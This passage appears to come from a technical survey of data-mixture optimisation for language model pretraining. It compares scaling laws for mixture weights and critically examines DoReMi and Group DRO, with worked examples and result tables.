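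The evidence that mixtures rank similarly at small and large scale is fairly strong. Chen, Murray and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between 30-million-parameter proxies and billion-parameter models. *Domain2Vec* compared six mixtures of ordinary web text and a knowledge-heavy corpus, ranging from all of one to all of the other, and measured the loss on 20 validation sets. The best mixture varied greatly between validation sets, but on each set the six ranked in nearly the same order at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

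The best weights do seem to change with scale, however. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) optimised the proportions of seven domains for a 774-million-parameter model, once for a budget of 0.3 billion tokens and once for 1.2 billion. They then trained the model with each mixture at both budgets. The table gives the perplexity of each run.

| Mixture | 0.3B tokens | 1.2B tokens |
|---|---|---|
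| Uniform | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Optimised for 0.3B tokens | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Optimised for 1.2B tokens | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each optimised mixture performs best at the budget it was optimised for, but only by about 0.4%. At 1.2 billion tokens, the mixture from the shorter run still achieves nine tenths of the improvement over the uniform mixture. The fourfold increase in data is also much smaller than the increase from a proxy run to a full training run.

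The change can be much larger when a domain is scarce, because a longer run at the same share repeats its text more often. DoReMi's weights also depend on the size of its proxy model.

### Laws that include the length of training

A law that includes scale lets a developer fit a formula on small runs and then minimise it for the full-size one. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, give the loss on domain i as

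Lᵢ = (Aᵢ / qᵢ^αᵢ) · (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

where qᵢ is the domain's share of the mixture and s is the number of training steps. The second bracket describes how loss falls during training. Bᵢ is the size of the part that training can remove, βᵢ how fast it shrinks, and Cᵢ the level that remains. The first bracket moves the whole curve up or down, with αᵢ measuring how sensitive the loss is to the domain's share. Aᵢ is a scale factor that Bᵢ and Cᵢ could absorb.

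The formula leaves out model size and the shares of all other domains, so it implies that replacing books with code changes the loss on scientific papers by the same amount as replacing books with Wikipedia. The best mixture can still change with s, because domains whose loss falls slowly make up more of the remaining loss later in training.

Ge and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and measured the loss every 5 billion. They fitted the law to all but the last measurement and predicted that one with an average error below 0.2%, though this extrapolates training length by only about 5%. In a harder test, they fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the losses on two others. It explained 97% of the variation in loss over training on average across The Pile's domains, but only 79% in the worst one. Much of that variation is the fall in loss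 during training that happens with any mixture. The mixtures they optimised at 280 million parameters also worked well at one billion, where they beat DoReMi's and roughly matched RegMix's on The Pile.

AutoScale concentrates on how the best mixture changes with the token budget D, for a model of fixed size. Kang and colleagues approximate the total loss over the domains as

Σᵢ [(Sᵢ + qᵢD)^(−γᵢ) + ℓᵢ]

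Here Sᵢ is the amount of text from domain i that would help as much as the text from the other domains does, γᵢ is the speed of learning, and ℓᵢ is the loss that more text cannot remove. Fitting the formula for m domains takes 2m + 1 runs. One run uses a uniform mixture, and each domain needs two more, one with about three times as much of its text and one with about a third as much. The fitted losses were within 1% of the measured ones on average.

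They then extrapolate the best mixture. Ignoring any benefit from training on other domains, let domain i contribute βᵢDᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss, where Dᵢ is its number of tokens. At the best allocation, one more token must reduce the loss equally in every domain, so γᵢβᵢDᵢ^(−γᵢ−1) equals the same value λ for all of them. Solving for Dᵢ gives a constant times λ^(−1/(1+γᵢ)), so as the budget grows and λ falls, each domain's token count grows as its own fixed power of 1/λ. The best allocations at two budgets are therefore enough to predict those at larger budgets.

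Suppose the best mixture for a budget of 1 billion tokens is 0.5 billion each of papers and web text, and the best for 3.5 billion is 1.5 billion of papers and 2 billion of web text. Papers have tripled and web text has quadrupled. Repeating the step gives 4.5 and 8 billion for a budget of 12.5 billion, then 13.5 and 32 billion for 45.5 billion. The share of web text rises from 50% to 57%, 64% and then 70%. Kang and colleagues found a similar trend on real data, with Wikipedia and scientific papers most valuable in short runs and varied web text taking a growing share in longer ones.

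They extrapolated the mixture from budgets of up to 0.6 billion tokens to budgets of 3 and 10 billion. At 3 billion, the average perplexity over the seven domains was 21.1, compared with 21.7 for both DoReMi and RegMix. The highest perplexity in any domain fell from above 39 to 34.2, but perplexity on scientific papers was 16.6, compared with 13.6 for RegMix. The comparison did not include the mixture found at 0.6 billion tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extrapolation.

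### The additive and joint laws

Neither of these laws includes the number of parameters N. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed two that include N, D and the mixture together. The additive law for the loss on one target domain is

L = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢqᵢ^γᵢ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a constant lower bound on the loss. The second term is the loss added by an imperfect mixture, where Cᵢ and γᵢ describe how much training on domain i helps the target. The last two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and dataset grow.

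Under this additive law, the ranking of mixtures, and therefore the best mixture, is the same at every scale. Because q appears only in the second term and N and D only in the last two, changing N or D shifts the loss of every mixture by the same amount, so the gap between any two mixtures stays constant. This also holds for an average over several targets, since each has its own formula of this form.

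In the joint law, A and B depend on the mixture:

L = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢqᵢ^γᵢ) + A(q) / N^α + B(q) / D^β

A(q) = (Σᵢ Cᵢᴬqᵢ)^γᴬ and B(q) = (Σᵢ Cᵢᴮqᵢ)^γᴮ

The coefficients Cᵢᴬ and Cᵢᴮ describe how text from domain i affects the penalties for a small model and for little data, and the exponents γᴬ and γᴮ allow these effects to be nonlinear. With these terms, the ranking of mixtures can change with scale. Suppose mixture P has a mixture penalty of 0.30 and a model-size penalty of 0.50, while Q has 0.34 and 0.44. Q is better, with a total of 0.78 against 0.80. If α = 1/3, making the model eight times larger halves both model-size penalties, and P is then better, with 0.55 against 0.56.

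Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with between 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using seven domains of SlimPajama. For models with 3 billion parameters, the average error was 1.39% with the additive law and 1.30% with the joint law. The joint law had a lower error on Wikipedia (2.1% against 4.5%) but a higher one on code (2.5% against 1.2%). In separate experiments on four to eight domains, 10 to 20 different mixtures were enough to fit the laws. The main fit used far more mixtures, and its training runs took about four times as much computation as a single 7-billion-parameter run.

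They used the additive law to choose two mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens. The first minimised the average loss over the seven domains, and the second minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text used in later training. The models scored 32% and 37% respectively on MMLU. A uniform mixture gave 30%, and SlimPajama's own proportions gave 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

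The joint law's extra flexibility brought little practical benefit in experiments with models that read both text and images. That law predicted that larger models should get more plain text, but the mixtures from the two laws performed about equally well in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Both laws also assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. The mixture that minimised the average loss gave Wikipedia 17% of training, although Wikipedia makes up only 3.8% of SlimPajama's 627 billion tokens. Training on 150 billion tokens with this mixture would use the Wikipedia text about once, but training on 1.5 trillion would use it nearly eleven times, so the best weights would probably change even if the additive law were otherwise exact.

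### Competition for capacity and noise from limited data

These formulas describe how loss behaves but don't explain why the best weights might move. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng propose an explanation based on two effects. They assume that all domains need some common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has rare skills of its own. A model has room for only a limited number of skills and learns the ones that reduce its training loss most, so rare skills from different domains compete for capacity. The second effect is noise, because the model learns a skill imprecisely if it has seen few examples. This noise shrinks with more data, but harder domains need more data to reduce it.

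Leaving aside the shared skills, suppose that the model learns the xᵢ most common skills of domain i. The loss on that domain is then approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ / xᵢ^bᵢ + Aᵢ / (qᵢD)^aᵢ + Eᵢ

The first term is the loss from skills that the model does not learn. The constant cᵢ measures how much each missing skill matters, and bᵢ is larger when rare skills are used less. The second term is the noise, where Aᵢ measures difficulty and aᵢ measures the speed of learning. Eᵢ is the floor. Training on mixture q divides the capacity N into parts xᵢ that minimise Σᵢ qᵢcᵢ/xᵢ^bᵢ.

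A small example with two domains shows how the best weights can change. The domains count equally in the evaluation, and both have c = 1 and b = 1. Capacity is measured in thousands of skills and data in millions of examples. The best division of capacity makes xᵢ proportional to the square root of qᵢ. With N = 5 and a 50/50 mixture, each domain gets 2.5 units of capacity and has a loss of 0.40 from missing skills. With an 80/20 mixture, the larger domain gets 3.33 units and has a loss of 0.30, while the smaller one gets 1.67 units and has a loss of 0.60, so the average rises to 0.45.

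If capacity is the only consideration, the 50/50 mixture is therefore best for every N. In general, a model trained on mixture q allocates its capacity to minimise the loss weighted by q, so if the evaluation weights the domains by w, the best choice is q = w. Dai and Zheng call this a critical limitation of the capacity model on its own, because in practice the best mixture usually differs from the target weights.

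The best weights start to change once the example includes noise. Let a = 1/2 for both domains, with A = 0.2 for the easier domain and 1.6 for the harder. The best weight for the harder domain would be 80% if only noise mattered and 50% if only capacity did, so with both it lies in between.

| Capacity N | Data D | Best share for the harder domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% |
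| 20 | 1 | 78% |
| 20 | 4 | 76% |
| 20 | 16 | 73% |

A larger model lacks fewer skills, so noise makes up more of its loss and the best mixture moves towards the harder domain. More data reduces the noise and moves the mixture back. Increasing both fourfold (N from 5 to 20 and D from 1 to 4) changes the best share only from 73% to 76%. Using the smallest model's best mixture for the largest model without increasing the data would make the average loss above the floor 3% higher than necessary.

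The complete formula fits real losses well. Dai and Zheng tested it on RegMix's 64 models of one billion parameters each, fitting each law to some of the mixtures and predicting the losses for the rest. The formula's average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law and 3.0% for BiMix. For 17 domains, it has 85 coefficients, compared with 595 for the additive law.

To test the predicted shift, they fitted the formula to models with 200 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. They then computed the best mixture for that scale and for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The larger model had a lower loss with the mixture computed for its own scale than with the one computed for the smaller scale. The result was the same when they went from 122 million parameters to one billion, and the extrapolated mixture there matched one that Shukor and colleagues had found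 by fitting the additive law to much larger models.

The theory also doesn't account for real domains sharing some rare skills. On synthetic data, the fitting error stayed low even when domains shared 40% of these skills.

### A capacity-aware law for mid-training

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, by Li, Gu and Zhang, starts from a similar allocation problem but reaches a simpler formula, called CAMEL:

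L(q, N) = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (ηᵢ^αᵢ · N^βᵢ), where ηᵢ = Σⱼ tᵢⱼqⱼ

The sum runs over hidden components of the text, such as factual recall or reasoning, instead of the named datasets. tᵢⱼ is the fraction of dataset j that belongs to component i, so ηᵢ is the component's total share of training. C is the floor, Kᵢ is the component's importance, αᵢ measures how fast its loss falls with more text, and βᵢ measures how fast it falls with a larger model. When the βᵢ differ, the best mixture shifts as the model size N grows, towards the components whose loss falls most slowly with size.

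The derivation does not really explain this shift. The allocation problem has no noise term, so Dai and Zheng's argument applies. If some mixture has the same make-up as the validation text, an exact solution would choose it at every size. The dependence on size appears when Li, Gu and Zhang simplify the solution by treating the components' combined demand for capacity as constant. CAMEL is therefore best judged as an empirical formula, by how well it predicts.

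They tested it in mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. The datasets were English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge. At each model size they tried a hand-set mixture and ten variants, each raising or lowering one dataset's share by 20%. The models were mixtures of experts. Those used to fit the law had 12 to 150 million active parameters (those used for each token), and the target model had 1.2 billion out of 55 billion in total.

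A second formula converts more than 200 validation losses into benchmark scores. It was fitted to only 80 model checkpoints, so it has more coefficients than data points, but it predicted 20 held-out checkpoints well.

CAMEL's mixture scored 53.2% on a weighted average of seven benchmarks. The mixture chosen with the laws of Shukor and colleagues scored 52.6%, the one chosen with the log-linear law 51.9%, and the one transferred directly from small models 51.4%. The best hand-set mixture, which Li, Gu and Zhang chose by testing many on the target model, scored 49.6%. CAMEL's 0.6-point lead over the laws of Shukor and colleagues is too small to be convincing, and much of it comes from a three-point difference on HumanEval, which is about five of the test's 164 problems.

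The best mixtures CAMEL predicted contained more knowledge text and less mathematics and code as models grew. In a separate comparison of three model sizes, going from the smallest to the largest reduced the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much as going from the smallest to the middle one. The ratio for mathematics was 2.4, so the loss on knowledge text fell relatively more with the last increase in size.

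### How far each law has gone beyond its data

The next table compares the scales at which researchers fitted and tested each law. M and B stand for millions and billions.

| Law | Fitted on | Tested on | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMix | 280M parameters, up to about 95B tokens | Same model, 100B tokens | 0.16–0.19% |
| AutoScale | 774M parameters, up to 0.6B tokens | Same model, 3B and 10B tokens | 1.0% for the fitted losses |
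| Additive | 412M to 1.4B parameters, 4B to 46B tokens | 3B parameters, 20B to 100B tokens | 1.39% |
| Joint | Same as additive | Same as additive | 1.30% |
| Capacity and noise | Some mixtures at 1B parameters | Other mixtures at the same size | 1.53% |
| CAMEL | 12M to 150M active parameters | Next size up for loss, 1.2B active for benchmarks | Lower than its rivals, shown only in a chart |

The errors are not directly comparable, because the domains, mixtures and extrapolation distances differ. The law with the shortest extrapolation had the lowest error. None of these tests extrapolates nearly as far as going from a 30-million-parameter proxy to a 32-billion-parameter model, which is about a thousand times larger.

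A law that predicts loss more accurately also doesn't always choose a better mixture. A law that underestimates the loss of every mixture by 3% still ranks them correctly, but one with errors of only 0.5% can choose wrongly between two mixtures that are 0.4% apart, like the optimised mixtures in the AutoScale experiment, if its errors differ between mixtures. Shukor and colleagues measured prediction errors at 3 billion parameters on only four mixtures, which is too few to show much about rankings.

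### Checks before the full run

A developer can check whether the best weights shift by repeating the search at two scales. If the weights hardly change between, for example, 30 and 300 million parameters, there is little reason to extrapolate. If they change by more than they do between runs that differ only in random seed, it is worth fitting a law that includes scale. At least a few runs should vary model size and token budget separately, because the two can shift the best weights in opposite directions.

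Anyone fitting such a law must decide how to divide the computation between model sizes. Li, Gu and Zhang compared five ways of doing so and found the lowest prediction errors when they concentrated the runs on the smallest sizes and the largest that the available computation allowed, with few in between. Some of the largest runs should stay out of the fit to test its predictions. Sedova and colleagues fitted their law to all sizes except the largest and then predicted that one. They also reported the share of training tokens that a developer would waste by using the predicted mixture instead of the best one, which is easier to interpret than an error in the loss.

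A developer can test the ranking directly by training larger models on mixtures that the search did not use. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) does this with the RegMix runs. It fits formulas to 512 one-million-parameter proxies, then compares the predicted and actual order of 256 mixtures at 60 million parameters and 64 at one billion, using rank correlation and the proportion of pairs in the right order. Even a linear formula recovered most of the ranking. At one billion parameters, however, the formulas' confidence intervals overlapped, so 64 mixtures were not enough to tell which formula was best.

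Most developers can afford far fewer large runs than that. By a standard approximation, an observed rank correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.97 with 64 mixtures, but 0.7 to 0.99 with eight. The correlation also depends on which mixtures are compared, because very good mixtures are easy to rank above very bad ones. A high correlation over a wide range is therefore weak evidence that small models rank the top candidates correctly. With only a few large runs, it makes more sense to compare the predicted best mixture with its closest rivals and with natural proportions.

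The small runs should also resemble the full one in other respects. If the full run will read a small domain four times, a proxy that reads it less than once cannot show the effect of repetition unless the developer shrinks the datasets to match, as Held and colleagues did. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) criticises proxy studies for using the same training settings, such as the learning rate, for every mixture. A mixture could then win because those settings suit it, and lose its lead when developers tune the settings for the full-size model.

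Transferring a mixture is less risky when the two models are closer in size. *MergeMix* (2026) found a mid-training mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it unchanged for a 16-billion-parameter one, where it beat a hand-tuned mixture. Searching at that size takes far more compute than training many tiny proxy models, but it assumes only that the mixture will still work when the model size doubles.

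## Searching for weights that protect the worst domain: DoReMi

The searches described so far train separate models on different mixtures, and nearly all of them minimise an average or a single loss. DoReMi instead adjusts the weights while one small model trains, giving more weight to the domains that model has learned least well. Identifying those domains is hard, and a 2019 study on much smaller models had already found two ways to get it wrong.

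### Topics instead of sentences, excess loss instead of loss

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, and it reached a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they added newswire text until reviews made up only 10% of the data, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and nine tenths of that average now came from news.

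The goal was to train a model that would do well on any sizeable part of its training data, without knowing in advance which part users would need. An existing objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest loss. With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth counts. This fails badly when applied to individual sentences, because those with the highest loss are often ungrammatical or garbled, so the model learns to predict text that nobody would want it to produce. Perplexity on reviews went above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news.

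The first repair was to protect topics instead of sentences. An algorithm sorted the sentences into ten topics, and the objective allowed the shares of the topics to change but not the sentences within each one. If topic z has a share p(z) of the training data, its share p′(z) in the worst case must satisfy

α · p′(z) ≤ p(z)

With α = 0.2, no topic's weight can exceed five times its share of the training data. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, and loss is highest on the smallest topic and lowest on the largest. The 10% topic gets its maximum weight of 50%, the 20% topic gets the remaining 50%, and the 70% topic gets none.

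The second repair concerned the loss. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so an objective based on raw loss concentrates on news even when the model has little left to learn there. Oren and colleagues replaced the loss on a sentence x from topic z with a baselined loss,

log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x)

where p(x | z) is the sentence's true probability within its topic and p_θ(x) is the probability the model gives it. The average of this difference over a topic is zero for a perfect model of that topic, however unpredictable the topic is. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, they estimated how unpredictable each topic is with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. Such a crude model overestimates unpredictability, but this does no harm if the error is about the same for every topic.

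When reviews made up 10% of the training mixture, the method with both repairs, called topic CVaR, lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. This reversed about half of the increase caused by adding news. Perplexity also fell by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news, and the model did worse on reviews. Ordinary training still gave better predictions for common news sentences. When all of the training text was reviews, so no protection was needed, a cautious setting of α = 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

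### The Group DRO update

Topic CVaR ranks the topics and gives the worst ones as much weight as the limit allows. Group DRO shifts weight gradually and has no such limit. For k domains with excess losses gᵢ(θ), it looks for

the parameters θ that minimise the maximum over q of Σᵢ qᵢ · gᵢ(θ)

For a fixed model, the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss, so the whole expression is a worst-group objective. The algorithm alternates between two small updates:

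qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(η · gᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(η · gⱼ)

θ ← θ − s · Σᵢ qᵢ · ∇gᵢ(θ)

Here η controls how fast the weights change, and s controls how fast the parameters change. The first line raises the weights of domains with high excess loss, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The second line is an ordinary training step with each domain's gradient scaled by its weight.

If three domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and η = 1, the exponentials are 1.649, 1.105 and 1. These sum to 3.754, so the new weights are about 0.439, 0.294 and 0.266. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten updates, the first domain would have 98% of the weight. This normally doesn't happen because the model improves on the domain with the most weight, and that domain's excess loss falls until another domain has the highest.

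### DoReMi's three steps

Xie, Pham and colleagues, who developed *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to find a mixture instead of a robust model. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the corpus's default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, measuring excess loss against the finished reference model. Record the weights at every step and average them.
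3. Train the full-size model in the normal way on text resampled with the averaged weights.

In the second step, every batch contains equal amounts of text from each domain on average, whatever the starting mixture, and the weights only scale the gradients. Group DRO requires non-negative losses, so DoReMi clips the excess loss to zero on every token that the proxy predicts better than the reference. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half, the true excess loss is zero but the clipped excess loss is 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight because the two models do better on different tokens, even if the proxy's average loss is no higher than the reference's.

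After each update, the method also mixes in a little of the uniform distribution:

qᵢ ← (1 − c) · qᵢ + c/k, with c = 0.001

This keeps every weight above zero, but small, lasting differences in loss can still make the weights very uneven. Suppose one of 22 domains holds nearly all the weight and another has an excess loss that stays 0.01 lower. With η = 1, the value Xie and colleagues used, the second domain's weight settles at about 0.4%, less than a tenth of an equal share. Xie and colleagues did not tune η or c extensively.

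Both small models train for as many steps as the full-size model. When the small models had 280 million parameters each and the full-size model had 8 billion, training both small models took 8% of the computation used to train the full-size one.

### Results on The Pile and the GLaM corpus

The main experiment used the 22 domains of The Pile, with the corpus's hand-set default proportions as both the baseline and the starting mixture. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. The table shows ten of the domains, with weights in per cent and the 8-billion-parameter models' losses in nats per token.

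| Domain | Default weight | DoReMi weight | Loss, default | Loss, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| GitHub | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| StackExchange | 9.3 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
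| Project Gutenberg books | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| PubMed Central papers | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| arXiv papers | 10.5 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.38 |

The loss fell in all 22 domains, with the average dropping from 1.64 to 1.40 and the highest loss in any domain from 1.71 to 1.46. On five tests of question answering and word prediction, average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. The model passed the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times sooner than the baseline reached it. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 34.9%, even though the model was trained on less Wikipedia text.

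Results were more modest on the corpus behind GLaM, an earlier Google model. Here the baseline and the starting mixture were uniform. A model trained on the weights from one run of DoReMi was about as accurate as the baseline, so the search had gained nothing. Xie and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using the weights from each round as the starting mixture for the next, until they stopped changing. The last column gives the weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tests. (*DoReMi* describes the corpus as having eight domains but lists weights for these six, which sum to 100%.)

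| Domain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Tuned on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 44% | 51% | 51% | 42% |
| Conversations | 10% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Books | 11% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Forums | 16% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| News | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

After the second round, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as one trained on the tuned weights, which is a good result for a method that doesn't use the tests to choose weights. But a developer without tuned weights to compare against would not have known that the first round was inadequate. On models with 280 million parameters, the second round's weights were slightly worse than the first's.

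### Better predictions on text the model hardly saw

Under DoReMi's weights, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 0.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers instead of 11 billion, and still predicted them better. Xie and colleagues hypothesise that very predictable domains need few examples, and that very unpredictable ones also need few because an untrained model already gives every token roughly the same probability. More of the training text can then come from domains in between, and they suggest that what the model learns there transfers to the rest.

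The toy example from the first section illustrates the first two parts. Each of its three domains uses the same three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token, the second produces the three with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them equally often, which matches the learner's initial predictions. In a simulation, DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, and predictions improved in all of them.

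The part about unpredictable domains cannot apply to The Pile. The models had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a model that assigns them all equal probability has a loss of about 12.5. The baseline's highest loss on any domain was 1.71, so every domain was far from random and had to be learned. The first part may be true of some domains, but the reported losses are too similar to identify which, with the baseline's between 1.58 and 1.71 on all 22 domains.

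That range is surprisingly narrow for a corpus that includes code, court opinions and film subtitles. In experiments with DoGE, a later method, a uniform baseline's loss ranged from 1.37 on GitHub to 3.89 on web pages.

Transfer is the most plausible part of the explanation, because a large and varied web crawl contains some text about almost everything. But a domain should still improve more when its own share rises than when it falls, and the reported losses don't show this pattern. The average improvement was 0.24 both for the nine domains whose weights rose and for the thirteen whose weights fell. The three largest improvements were on Project Gutenberg, Wikipedia and OpenWebText2, all of which lost weight. The gain is also remarkably large. Among the baselines, going from one billion to eight billion parameters lowered the average loss by 0.23, about as much as changing the mixture did.

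An independent test found a smaller and less consistent gain. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of The Pile. With DoReMi's published weights, average perplexity was 0.7% higher than with the default proportions. Xie and colleagues had computed those weights with a different tokenizer. They supplied new weights for the tokenizer Albalak and colleagues used, and these lowered perplexity by 2.6%. It is unclear why the tokenizer matters so much.

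Even with the new weights, DoReMi did not improve perplexity in every domain. Of the four mixing methods compared, the default proportions gave the lowest perplexity in seven domains, so DoReMi must have been worse there. Across all 22 domains, DoReMi was best on three, worst on two and neither on the other 17. This is roughly what one would expect of a method that avoids bad results without aiming for the best.

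### The size of the proxy model

Xie and colleagues also ran DoReMi with reference and proxy models of other sizes, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of weights.

| Proxy size | Average loss | Highest loss in any domain | Accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default proportions) | 1.64 | 1.71 | 20.0% |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 | 21.1% |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 | 22.5% |
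| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 | 26.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 | 22.4% |

All four sets of weights beat the default proportions in every domain. Xie and colleagues consider DoReMi robust to the proxy's size because the large model reached the baseline's accuracy almost twice as fast even with weights from the 150-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter proxies. But the headline result is the best of the four by a wide margin, as the other three raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

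The one-billion-parameter proxy produced a very different mixture from the 280-million-parameter one. It gave OpenWebText2 the largest weight, 33%, and reduced Pile-CC from 61% to 12%. The combined share of these two web text sources fell from 71% to 45%, and PubMed abstracts rose from 1% to 15%, so the change was more than a swap between similar sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have several local minima. If so, the minima are not equally good, since the resulting 8-billion-parameter models differ by 0.14 in average loss.

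The larger proxies were also poor language models themselves. The next table gives average losses when the proxy and the final model are the same size.

| Size of both models | Default proportions | Resampled with DoReMi weights | The proxy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| 510 million | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| 760 million | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.02 |

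At 510 million parameters and above, the proxy had a higher loss than the baseline in every domain. Group DRO is meant to produce a robust model, but here the domain weights it found during training were more useful than the model itself. The table also shows that the gain from resampling was 0.19 at 280 million parameters and only 0.02 to 0.04 at larger sizes. At 510 million, the highest loss in any domain did not improve. The gain of 0.04 at one billion parameters is about a 4% reduction in perplexity, close to what Albalak and colleagues measured at the same size.

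Xie and colleagues attribute the proxy's weakness to reweighting, which scales the gradients, whereas the final model trains on resampled text. The proxy in *DoGE* had the same weakness even though that method has no worst-case objective, which supports their explanation. Another disadvantage is that the DoReMi proxy samples all domains equally, so it trains on only about 4.8 billion tokens of Pile-CC, however much weight that text gets. A model whose data is resampled with a 61% weight on Pile-CC trains on 64 billion. Larger models may gain more from the additional text, which would help explain why the gap between the proxy and the resampled model widens with size.

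Averaging the domain weights over training has a theoretical basis when the losses are convex. The averages of the weights and parameters then approach a solution of the worst-case problem, even if the individual steps keep circling around it. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for DoReMi the average is a heuristic. The average also hides changes over time. A domain that had all the weight in the first half of training and none in the second has the same average as one that had half the weight throughout.

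### What the worst-case objective contributes

A better mixture can lower the loss on the worst domain just by lowering the loss everywhere. In the main experiment on The Pile, the highest loss fell by 0.25 and the average by 0.24. This is evidence that DoReMi found a good mixture, but almost no evidence that it specifically protects the worst domain.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the worst-case objective determines the weights. Let r be the starting mixture, and suppose the reference model is the best possible model for it. Then the weighted sum of excess losses, Σᵢ rᵢ · gᵢ(θ), cannot be negative for any model of the same design. So no such model can beat the reference in every domain, and the lowest possible worst-case excess loss is zero. The reference model achieves this, and it is the best model for the weights r, so solving DoReMi's problem exactly would return the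 starting mixture.

Real runs produce different weights because training is incomplete. The proxy model starts untrained but is compared with a fully trained reference model, so the averaged weights largely reflect which domains the proxy was slow to learn. In the runs that Xie and colleagues plotted, some domains started with very high weights that fell sharply within the first 50,000 steps. Giving more text to domains that are slow to learn may well be a good idea, but it is different from protecting the worst domain in the final model. The baseline in topic CVaR avoids the problem because it depends only on each topic's text, not on a starting mixture.

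Xie and colleagues tested whether the baseline is necessary by removing parts of the excess loss, using models with 280 million parameters. When the weights followed the proxy model's raw loss, the highest loss in any domain rose from 2.39 with the default mixture to 2.66, even though this variant targeted high raw loss. When the weights favoured the domains where the reference model's loss was lowest, it rose to 4.27. The test does not compare a worst-case objective with an average one.

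The closest comparison comes from DoGE, a method that aims to lower the average loss by giving more weight to domains whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the other domains. Its developers, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, used proxies with 82 million parameters to find weights for the seven domains of SlimPajama, then trained models with 684 million parameters.

| Mixture | Average perplexity | Highest perplexity in any domain |
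|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.5 | 49.1 |
| DoReMi, 10,000 proxy steps | 17.2 | 56.1 |
| DoReMi, 50,000 proxy steps | 16.1 | 42.6 |
| DoGE, 10,000 proxy steps | 15.8 | 44.6 |

With the longer proxy run, the results look like the trade-off that theory predicts. DoReMi's highest domain perplexity was 4.5% lower than DoGE's, but its average was 2% higher. Compared with the uniform mixture, DoReMi lowered perplexity on books, Wikipedia and both web collections but raised it by 16% on arXiv papers, 9% on GitHub and 7% on StackExchange. With the shorter run, DoReMi's highest and average perplexities were both worse than the uniform mixture's.

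The advantage on the worst domain did not appear when Kang and colleagues compared DoReMi with AutoScale, which minimises the average. They took DoReMi's weights from the DoGE experiments, and the highest perplexity in any domain with those weights was 39.4. This was worse than with AutoScale, and worse than the 37.4 with the LLaMA models' hand-set proportions. Reusing weights from another experiment is not quite a fair test of DoReMi, but developers who adopt published weights do the same.

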